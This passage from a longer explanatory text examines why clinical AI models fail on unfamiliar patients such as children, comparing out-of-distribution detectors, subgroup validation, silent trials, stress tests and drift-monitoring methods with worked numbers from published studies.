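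Changing the clinic had a much smaller effect on the same model, with an AURC of 0.8%. Choosing the best score for a particular clinic was also difficult, because one method was the best of the nine on unfamiliar images from a hospital in New York but fell behind on those from Barcelona. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores could reliably prevent silent failures. The networks they tested are old now, but unfamiliar images that resemble the wrong familiar class are a problem for networks of any age.

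### Distance to the training data

A distance-based detector ignores how confident the model is and measures how far the record is from the training records. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here x is the patient's list of values, μ is the list of training averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and how the values vary together. Suppose the adults in the training data average 170 cm and 75 kg, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 15 kg and a correlation of 0.6. A patient who is 190 cm and 105 kg is two standard deviations above average on both, and the distance is 2.2. A patient who is 190 cm and 45 kg is also two standard deviations from average on each value, so a range check on each field would pass both patients. But the second patient's distance is 4.5, because tall people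 seldom weigh so little.

A toddler who is 87 cm and 12 kg has a distance of about 8, so a detector that uses height and weight would easily flag the toddler. But many hospital models use neither. Suppose a model has 100 independent, bell-shaped inputs, and the toddler's heart rate is three standard deviations above the adult average while everything else is ordinary. A typical adult's squared distance is about 100, give or take 14. The toddler's is about 108, which is well within the normal range because the high heart rate adds less to the total than the usual variation in the other 99 inputs.

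A nearest-neighbour detector instead computes a new patient's average distance to, for example, the ten most similar training patients. This helps when the training patients form clusters. If a model learned from young trauma patients and elderly heart patients, a record halfway between the two groups is close to the overall average but has no close neighbours.

For images, developers usually measure distance between a neural network's internal features, because raw pixels are hard to compare. These features can leave out what makes an image unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network's training had not required it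 to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

The researchers found that, in larger networks, using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were poor for others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which kind the model will receive. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports a related problem. Most of the 40 detectors tested did much worse when an artefact in the image looked unlike the region the model relies on for its task, although one might expect a stranger-looking artefact to be easier to detect.

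At least one paper tests detection directly on children. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a detector that compares an X-ray's features with those of the average adult chest X-ray and flags anything more than three standard deviations away. It flagged 85.4% of children's chest X-rays, but also wrongly flagged 14.9% of adults'. If the distances had followed a bell curve, it would have flagged only about 0.3% of adults'.

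The detector also flagged 85.2% of X-rays from a Spanish hospital's collection. The children's images came from a separate collection too, so the detector may have reacted to differences in equipment and image processing. It might do worse on a child X-rayed on the hospital's own machine. The children ranged in age from infancy to 18, which could have made detection harder because some teenagers' X-rays look much like adults'.

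### Models of the data itself

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. Because it learns only from familiar records, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt record, called the reconstruction error, is the score for unfamiliarity.

Suppose a very simple autoencoder compresses the two blood-pressure readings into one number, and has learned that the lower reading is two-thirds of the upper one. It rebuilds 120/80 perfectly, but it rebuilds 120/40 as about 102/68, an error large enough to flag the record. It also rebuilds a toddler's 90/60 perfectly, and even an impossible 900/600, because both follow the pattern. Real autoencoders learn more complicated patterns, but they can also miss an unfamiliar record that follows those patterns.

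Staff can see which field had the largest error, so a warning can read "Unusual record: potassium", which is more useful to a nurse than "Unusual record" alone. Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend checking whether doctors consider the highlighted fields clinically relevant.

Another kind of data model, the normalizing flow, estimates how probable a record is under the training distribution. In the Amsterdam intensive-care data that Zadorozhny and colleagues used, a flow almost perfectly separated patients on the last day of their stay from those four or five days from discharge. It also detected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90, while an autoencoder's was above 0.70. For patients like these, an eligibility rule would be impossible to write or would come too late.

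All such models have the same weakness when outcomes are rare. If only a few of the training patients died, the model assigns low probability to the records of dying patients, and the detector may flag them as unfamiliar. The tool would then withhold its score for some of the patients it is meant to identify.

### The intensive-care benchmark

The broadest comparison on patient records is the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. It tested seven models of the data and 17 detectors that attach to a trained predictor, on two American intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. In one test, patients from the other database were the unfamiliar group. In another, the detectors learned from patients over 70 and had to flag younger adults. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors, the first three attached to the same type of neural network:

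| Detector | eICU: other database | eICU: younger adults | MIMIC-IV: other database | MIMIC-IV: younger adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.52 | Above 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.50 | Above 0.99 | 0.57 |

Several methods recognised records from the other database almost perfectly, but none did much better than chance at recognising younger adults. The methods that succeeded on the other database may have detected differences in record-keeping more than differences in patients, because the inputs included how many times staff took each measurement, which varies between hospitals.

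The detectors may also have done poorly because a 69-year-old and a 71-year-old can have nearly identical records, in which case failing to separate them may not matter. This doesn't explain the results of another test, in which the researchers multiplied one feature by ten, as a unit error might. The best detectors in that test had AUROCs of 0.84 on eICU and 0.78 on MIMIC-IV. A simple unit or range check could catch many of these errors with fewer false alarms.

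The benchmark included only adults. A toddler probably differs more from a 75-year-old than a 60-year-old does, so the near-chance figures don't apply directly to children.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also removed patients with missing values, which are common in practice and could make detection harder. When a pipeline fills in a missing field with the training average, that field adds nothing to the Mahalanobis distance. For the toddler with no blood-pressure reading, filling in the adult average would make the record look more familiar.

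### Newer detectors

Progress since then has been modest. In a July 2026 doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri still concluded that detectors catch the obvious cases but struggle with subtle shifts.

The strongest recent result comes from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*. They worked with foundation models for tables, which read a set of labelled examples and use them to classify a new record. With such models, a patient from a new hospital can look as unfamiliar as a patient with an unknown disease. (The paper's own example is a new seller in an online marketplace.) CCD reduces this confusion in four steps:

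1. Remove one group, such as a hospital, from the labelled examples.
2. Score the removed records against the remaining examples, using three distances and the model's confidence.
3. Repeat this for other groups to learn which scores are normal for newcomers.
4. Compare each new record with those scores, and combine the four results, giving less weight to distances that change a lot for newcomers.

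On 14 tables from various fields, CCD had an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.744 for a tuned nearest-neighbour detector and 0.566 for confidence alone. Combining the methods helped because they failed in different cases. On four tables, including one about dementia, confidence had an AUROC of 0.24 or less, while CCD had at least 0.77.

However, catching 95% of the unfamiliar records meant flagging 50.3% of the familiar ones. CCD is also poorly suited to some patients, because it is designed to accept new groups whose possible outcomes are known and to flag only unknown outcomes. For a tool that predicts whether a patient will need intensive care, a child has the same two possible outcomes as an adult. CCD would therefore accept the child, even though the same heart rate means something different in a child than in an adult. Wu and colleagues did not test CCD on children.

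A leukaemia study shows what a detector can add to a confidence threshold. In *International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes*, Turki, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a French model on patients from 20 centres. The model uses routine blood results to distinguish three types of leukaemia. A strict confidence threshold raised the AUROC for the most common type in adults from 0.82 to 0.94 but excluded between 71% and 93% of adult patients.

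The researchers then built an outlier filter from two standard methods. One splits the data at random to isolate unusual records, and the other compares the density of the data around a record with the density around its neighbours. Among patients below the confidence threshold, the filter removed 55% of the wrong predictions and 24% of the right ones. The researchers also tested it on patients who had none of the three leukaemias, for whom any prediction would be wrong. It excluded 88% of those with a high white-cell count and 78% of those with a low one.

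The adult model had an AUROC of 0.75 for the most common childhood type, and the confidence threshold again excluded too many patients. Retraining the model on children's records raised the AUROC for that type to 0.95.

### How many flags are right

If unfamiliar patients are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false, as with alerts for rare findings. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 records, 20 of them from unfamiliar patients, and the detector catches 19 of those 20 (95%).

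| False-positive rate | False alarms among 980 familiar records | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 29 | 66% (about two in three) |
| 5% | 49 | 68 | 28% |
| 15% | 147 | 166 | 11% |
| 50% | 490 | 509 | 4% (about one in 27) |

The chest X-ray detector is close to the third row, although it catches 17 of the 20 instead of 19. CCD is in the last row. If checking a flag takes one minute, staff would spend half an hour per 1,000 records with the detector in the first row and eight and a half hours with the one in the last row. With that many flags, staff would probably develop alert fatigue and ignore them.

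The hospital could raise the threshold and accept more misses, or use the detector only where unfamiliar patients are common. If 500 of the 1,000 records were OOD, two in three flags would be correct even with a 50% false-positive rate. But if those unfamiliar patients are children, an age rule would identify them with far fewer false alarms.

### Unusual records and wrong predictions

Even a correct flag means only that the record is unusual. If the tool still predicts correctly for half of the unfamiliar patients, only about one in 54 of the last row's flags marks an unfamiliar patient with a wrong prediction.

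Sometimes the unusual part of a record has no effect on the prediction. Suppose a model calculates its score as three times the width of the heart and gives image brightness a weight of zero. A very bright X-ray is far from the training data, but its score is the same as it would be at normal brightness. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made changes of this kind inside two chest X-ray models. They altered the internal features in six ways that left all 18 outputs the same. A monitor of the features raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did. (These monitors compared batches of 200 images, but the argument also holds for a single patient.)

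Other flags identify a real problem that may not affect the prediction. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that a distance-based test flagged 78 of 898 chest X-rays, and 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, most often poor positioning. A radiographer would want to know about these problems, but a large pneumonia can still be obvious on a badly positioned X-ray.

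A model can work well at a hospital where nearly all the patients are unlike those it was trained on. In the tests by Ulmer and colleagues, models trained on one intensive-care database predicted deaths well in another, although the two hardly overlapped. A detector as good as those in the benchmark would have flagged nearly every patient in the second database, and most of the predictions it withheld would have been useful.

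Unfamiliar patients get worse predictions on average in some settings. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues studied 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. At all five, predictions were markedly worse for patients with a high reconstruction error.

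The study measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). This score rises with the death rate even if every predicted risk equals the true risk. In that case, it is about 0.03 for patients with a 3% risk and 0.09 for patients with a 10% risk. If unusual patients were also sicker, some of the difference in score between them and other patients would appear with any model.

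The opposite error, a familiar-looking record with a wrong prediction, also occurred in the Dutch data. At one hospital, the predictions remained worse than expected even after the researchers reweighted its patients to resemble those at the other four. If the cause is a semantic shift, a detector that uses only the inputs can't identify it.

The same problem can occur with a two-year-old if the tool doesn't use age, height or weight. If the values it uses could belong to an adult, the distance is small and the autoencoder rebuilds the record well. Only the age rule would stop the prediction, and it needs the age to be in the record.

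## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

A two-year-old's record that looks like an adult's can pass every check that examines one patient at a time. The errors become obvious if someone compares the tool's results for a hundred two-year-olds with what happened to them, but only if that person analyzes the children separately from the adults.

### How an average hides a small group

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 0.90, and children make up 2% of the patients who have the disease. If its sensitivity in children falls to 0.50, the overall figure becomes

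$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.892$$

The tool now misses half of the sick children, up from a tenth, but its overall sensitivity has fallen by only 0.8 percentage points because children make up just 2% of true cases. The overall fall equals the group's share of true cases multiplied by the fall in sensitivity within the group (0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008).

A hospital could not distinguish a fall that small from chance. For a sensitivity p measured on n true cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

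$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 true cases, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% is 1.9 percentage points, more than twice the fall of 0.8 points. The hospital would need over 5,000 true cases to shrink the margin to the size of the fall. But about 20 of the 1,000 cases are children, and the tool finds only about 10 of them. The confidence interval for 10 out of 20 runs from about 30% to 70%, well below 90%, so checking children separately would reveal the fault.

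The same arithmetic applies to patients whose notes are in second-language English, or to one clinic whose laboratory codes the pipeline can't read. Hospitals therefore need results broken down by age, language and site. The age bands must be narrow, because a single figure for everyone under 18 can hide poor results in babies when results in teenagers are better, as it did for collapsed lungs in South Korea.

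### How many cases a group needs

Showing that a tool works in a patient group takes more cases than showing that it fails badly there. If a tool finds 18 of 20 sick children, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

| True cases in the group | Margin around a sensitivity of 90% |
|---|---|
| 35 | ±10 points |
| 140 | ±5 points |
| 860 | ±2 points |

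If one in ten of the children tested has the disease, finding 140 true cases requires testing 1,400 children. Few general hospitals can do that quickly, so they may have to pool results with other hospitals, which makes differences between sites harder to see.

A perfect score in a small group is easy to misread. After Kwong and colleagues fixed the image-format problem in their kidney ultrasound model, they retrained it and ran a second silent trial. They reported a sensitivity of 100% in girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But the girls had only six obstructed kidneys in total, and the lower limit for six out of six is 54% by a standard exact method. The reported interval probably came from resampling the data, which can't produce a failure when all six results are successes.

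Splitting the results into too many groups can produce false alarms. Four age bands, two languages and three sites make 24 groups. If the tool works equally well in all of them and the hospital tests each at the usual 5% level, at least one still has a 71% chance of looking significantly different. A bad result in one small group is a good reason to collect more cases from it, but not yet proof of a fault.

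### Local validation and silent trials

The quickest test before use is local validation, in which a hospital runs the model on its past patients' records and compares the outputs with the known outcomes. The test can cover several years of children's records in an afternoon. However, old records are tidier than live ones because late results have arrived and staff have corrected mistakes.

A silent trial runs the model on current patients without showing anyone the output, so it also tests the live data. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, it can show whether inputs arrive reliably, whether patterns of missing data change in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also counting how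 often the model is run on patients it does not support. If the tool is for adults, that count would include any children.

Silent trials are better at showing that a model is failing than at showing why. When the kidney ultrasound model's AUROC fell to 0.50, the team first suspected the cause was the patient mix, since these patients were younger than those in the training data and differed in which kidney was obstructed. Adding age and the affected side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then found the cause by examining the image files. The corrected and retrained model had an AUROC of 0.91 on new patients in the second trial.

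Prospective testing of any kind seems to be rare. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to a registered prospective trial. Hospitals may run silent trials without registering them, so the share tested prospectively could be higher. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on silent trials, says she would like them to be mandatory.

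### Stress tests

Some dangerous conditions are so rare that even a long silent trial may not include them. In a stress test, researchers take a real record, make the patient's values worse and check whether the predicted risk rises. They don't have to wait for an outcome, because medical knowledge tells them which way the risk should move. (The paired-rewrite test for notes is similar, except that there the answer should stay the same.)

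Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They started with data from patients who had survived and had healthy values, then changed vital signs such as breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure to levels that doctors consider critical. They also created 12 cases in which the patient gradually got worse.

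The table shows how often three models predicted a risk high enough to raise an alert. An LSTM is a neural network for measurements taken over time, and the channel-wise version first processes each type of measurement separately.

| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critical vital sign | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Several critical vital signs | 6% | 46% | 69% |
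| Gradual worsening | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The logistic regression did badly partly because its predicted risk could only rise or fall steadily as a vital sign increased. Very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous, but the model could link only one of them to higher risk. When the researchers raised six vital signs to critical levels together, its predicted risk fell in every case. A transformer, a more modern network, responded better and recognised both high and low blood pressure, but it still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

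The paper reports that the models missed 66% of the "injuries" overall. This doesn't show that a hospital using such models would miss the same share of its real critical injuries, as Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* claims. Nearly all of the 177,507 test cases came from the records of just five patients. The researchers also counted any patient with persistently critical values as a death, although many such patients survive with treatment. And there may be no real patients who breathe dangerously slowly for two days while everything else stays normal.

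The direction of the change is stronger evidence of a fault than the percentage. A model is faulty if its predicted risk falls when six vital signs become critical, whatever the patient's true risk is. The same test would expose the fault in the invented heart-rate model, which gives a newborn a lower risk as the heart slows.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A tool that passes all these tests can still fail later, when the patients, equipment or software changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes methods for monitoring a model's inputs, its outputs, or its accuracy once the true outcomes are known.

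| What the hospital monitors | When the data arrive | A fault it could reveal | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Immediately | Lactate results stop arriving | A familiar value has a new meaning |
| Outputs | Immediately | The share of patients with an alert halves | Wrong scores in a small group |
| Outcomes | After days, months or years | Half of the sick children had low scores | Errors in patients nobody followed up |

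Outcome monitoring should include more than the AUROC. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates, which a hospital tracking only the AUROC would have missed.

Language models need an extra check because a supplier can change the model even when the patients stay the same. In another study from the review, researchers asked GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it answered 25.5% of them differently. Some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between attempts. A hospital can measure that variation by running a fixed set of cases twice on the same day, then repeat the set every month to check for changes beyond it.

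Outcomes are the best evidence but arrive slowly. If a tool predicts death within two weeks, the hospital has to wait two weeks for each result and much longer to record enough deaths to judge the tool. With one sick child a week, it takes five months to collect 20 cases and nearly three years to collect 140. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials can measure an earlier outcome correlated with the one of interest. For example, a hospital could count transfers to intensive care in the meantime.

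### A kidney-disease model at a children's hospital

Morse, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model*, had to wait a year for their outcomes. The model predicts which children will develop chronic kidney disease in the 3 to 12 months after a stay at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California. The researchers trained it on 4,879 past admissions and ran it silently on 1,270 new ones in 2019. They then compared the old and new data using three metrics that don't require outcomes:

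- **Standardised mean differences** measure how far the average of each input has moved, in standard deviations. Of the 75 inputs, 66 had changed significantly.
- **A membership model** tries to tell whether a record is old or new. Its AUROC was 0.71, well above guessing.
- **Response distributions** show how the predicted risks are spread. These also differed significantly.

The data for all three were available in October 2019. A year later, the outcomes showed that the model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 on the old data.

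This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model in one period, so we can't tell from it how often the metrics would raise a false alarm. Morse and colleagues say their results are not enough to set an alarm threshold. The fall in AUROC is also uncertain, because only 20 children were known to have developed the disease and 70% of the admissions had too little follow-up data to tell whether the child had. A standard formula gives an interval of about 0.50 to 0.76 around the new AUROC, although the fall was significant in the study's own test (p = 0.033).

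One likely cause of the shift was a fall in acute kidney injury, from 37.7% of admissions to 19.1%, after the hospital joined a programme to prevent it. Another possible cause is that the training data included only children who had at least two follow-up blood tests. Doctors probably order those tests for the children they worry about most. In live use, nobody can select patients this way, because the tests haven't happened yet when the model makes its prediction.

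### Tests for distribution shift

Many current shift tests follow a design that Rabanser and colleagues developed from earlier statistical methods. The version that worked best in their experiments uses the model's own outputs:

1. Run the model on a batch of familiar cases and a batch of new ones, and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
2. For each answer, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
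3. Raise an alarm if any gap is significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With ten possible answers, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005.

The experiments used small pictures of digits and everyday objects, altered in various ways. The test detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 70% with 1,000. Shifts that affected few images were harder to detect, and when only one image in ten had changed, the test detected 54% of shifts with 1,000 images. A hospital where one patient in fifty is a child should therefore test the children's data as a separate batch.

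An alarm shows only that the data have changed. In one experiment, a model trained on photographs of objects taken from one side was just as accurate on photographs taken from the other, although the test detected the shift. With enough patients, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. If the average age of 10,000 patients is 60 and that of the next 10,000 is 61, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times (assuming a standard deviation of 20 years), but one extra year hardly affects most predictions.

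To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate new cases from old ones, then having people label the cases it scores as most typical of the new data. If the medical model is wrong about many of these, the shift is probably harmful. A hospital could ask a doctor to review 50 such records instead of checking them all.

### Harmful shifts in Toronto

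*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The study used the records of 143,049 adults at seven Toronto hospitals.

Some results would have been hard to predict. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, it found shifts when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. After the change in BNP testing, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The researchers looked at many diagnostic groups, so some of the largest falls may be partly due to chance.

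Whether the detector found a shift also depended on the time window. It found none when it compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when it used a moving 14-day window.

*Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, a 2023 version of the study, defines a harmful shift as any statistically significant one. By that definition, it found a harmful shift in patients aged 45 to 64, although the model's AUROC for them did not fall.

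The 2025 version also reports that retraining the model after each alarm worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals. The reported gain in AUROC over a model that was never updated was 0.44 during the pandemic. That is surprisingly large. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the old model's would have had to be 0.56 or lower, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Detecting harmful shifts without outcomes

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to detect only the shifts that make a model less accurate. D3M relies on disagreement among the many slightly different models that can fit the same training data. These models mostly agree about familiar patients, but may disagree about patients for whom the training data do not determine the answer.

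1. **Train.** The developers build a neural network whose last layer is a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The average prediction is the tool's answer, and each random draw from the range gives an alternative version of the model.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of familiar patients, draw many versions, and count how often each version disagrees with the tool's answer. They keep the highest disagreement rate and repeat this for many batches.
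3. **Deploy.** The hospital calculates the same figure for each batch of new patients, and an alarm goes off if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

Suppose that in nine out of ten batches of 50 familiar patients, the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the tool is below 16%. If one version then disagrees with the tool about 11 of 50 new patients, or 22%, the alarm goes off. The hospital doesn't need the patients' outcomes or the original training data, which privacy rules may prevent it from keeping.

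The table shows how often D3M and two older methods detected shifts known to reduce accuracy. Black box shift detection is the kind of output test that Rabanser and colleagues favoured. Detectron also uses disagreement, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during use.

| Data and batch size | D3M | Detectron | Black box shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 patients | 38% | 24% | 13% |
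| Heart disease, 20 patients | 25% | 57% | 22% |
| Heart disease, 50 patients | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Lymph-node slides, 10 images | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Lymph-node slides, 20 images | 93% | 100% | 38% |
| Lymph-node slides, 50 images | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M was usually not the best method, and its heart-disease results were very noisy. With 50 patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that larger batches may be necessary.

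In a test on hospital records, researchers used data from before 2018 to train a model that predicts death within 14 days, then applied it to later patients. The model's accuracy hardly changed and D3M raised few alarms, which shows the method's main advantage. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients from other age groups to the test data. Accuracy fell clearly, and both D3M and the other methods detected the change.

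This result may not carry over to children. If all versions of the model have learned from adults that a heart rate of 130 is dangerous, they will agree on the wrong prediction for the toddler. Like the detectors for single patients, D3M can't identify a change in what the inputs mean without outcomes or outside medical knowledge.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every two weeks, gives an average of 1.3 false alarms a year. Running it separately for ten groups of patients gives 13, and someone has to investigate each one.

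### When the tool changes its own results

Outcome data can mislead too, because a working tool changes what happens to patients. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* gives the example of a patient whose severe triage score leads to rapid treatment, which prevents the bad outcome. The correct score then looks wrong in the data.

Suppose a tool correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of needing intensive care. Doctors treat them early, so 20 need intensive care instead of 40. The tool now seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains it on these results, it will learn to give similar patients a 20% risk. That may be too low to raise an alert, so doctors stop treating them early, and 40 in 100 need intensive care again.

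Missed cases that are never diagnosed make a tool seem more sensitive than it is. Suppose 100 children have a disease and the tool finds 50. Doctors do no further tests on the children it clears, and only 10 of the 50 it missed return and receive the correct diagnosis. The hospital's records show 60 sick children, 50 of whom the tool found, so its sensitivity seems to be 83% when it is 50%.

Silent-trial data don't have these distortions, because nobody acts on the tool's output. Once the tool is in use, the hospital can test a random sample of the patients the tool clears. If the 50 missed children are among 1,000 whom the tool cleared, testing 60 of the 1,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the test is painful or involves radiation, a second doctor could review those 60 records instead, without seeing the tool's output.
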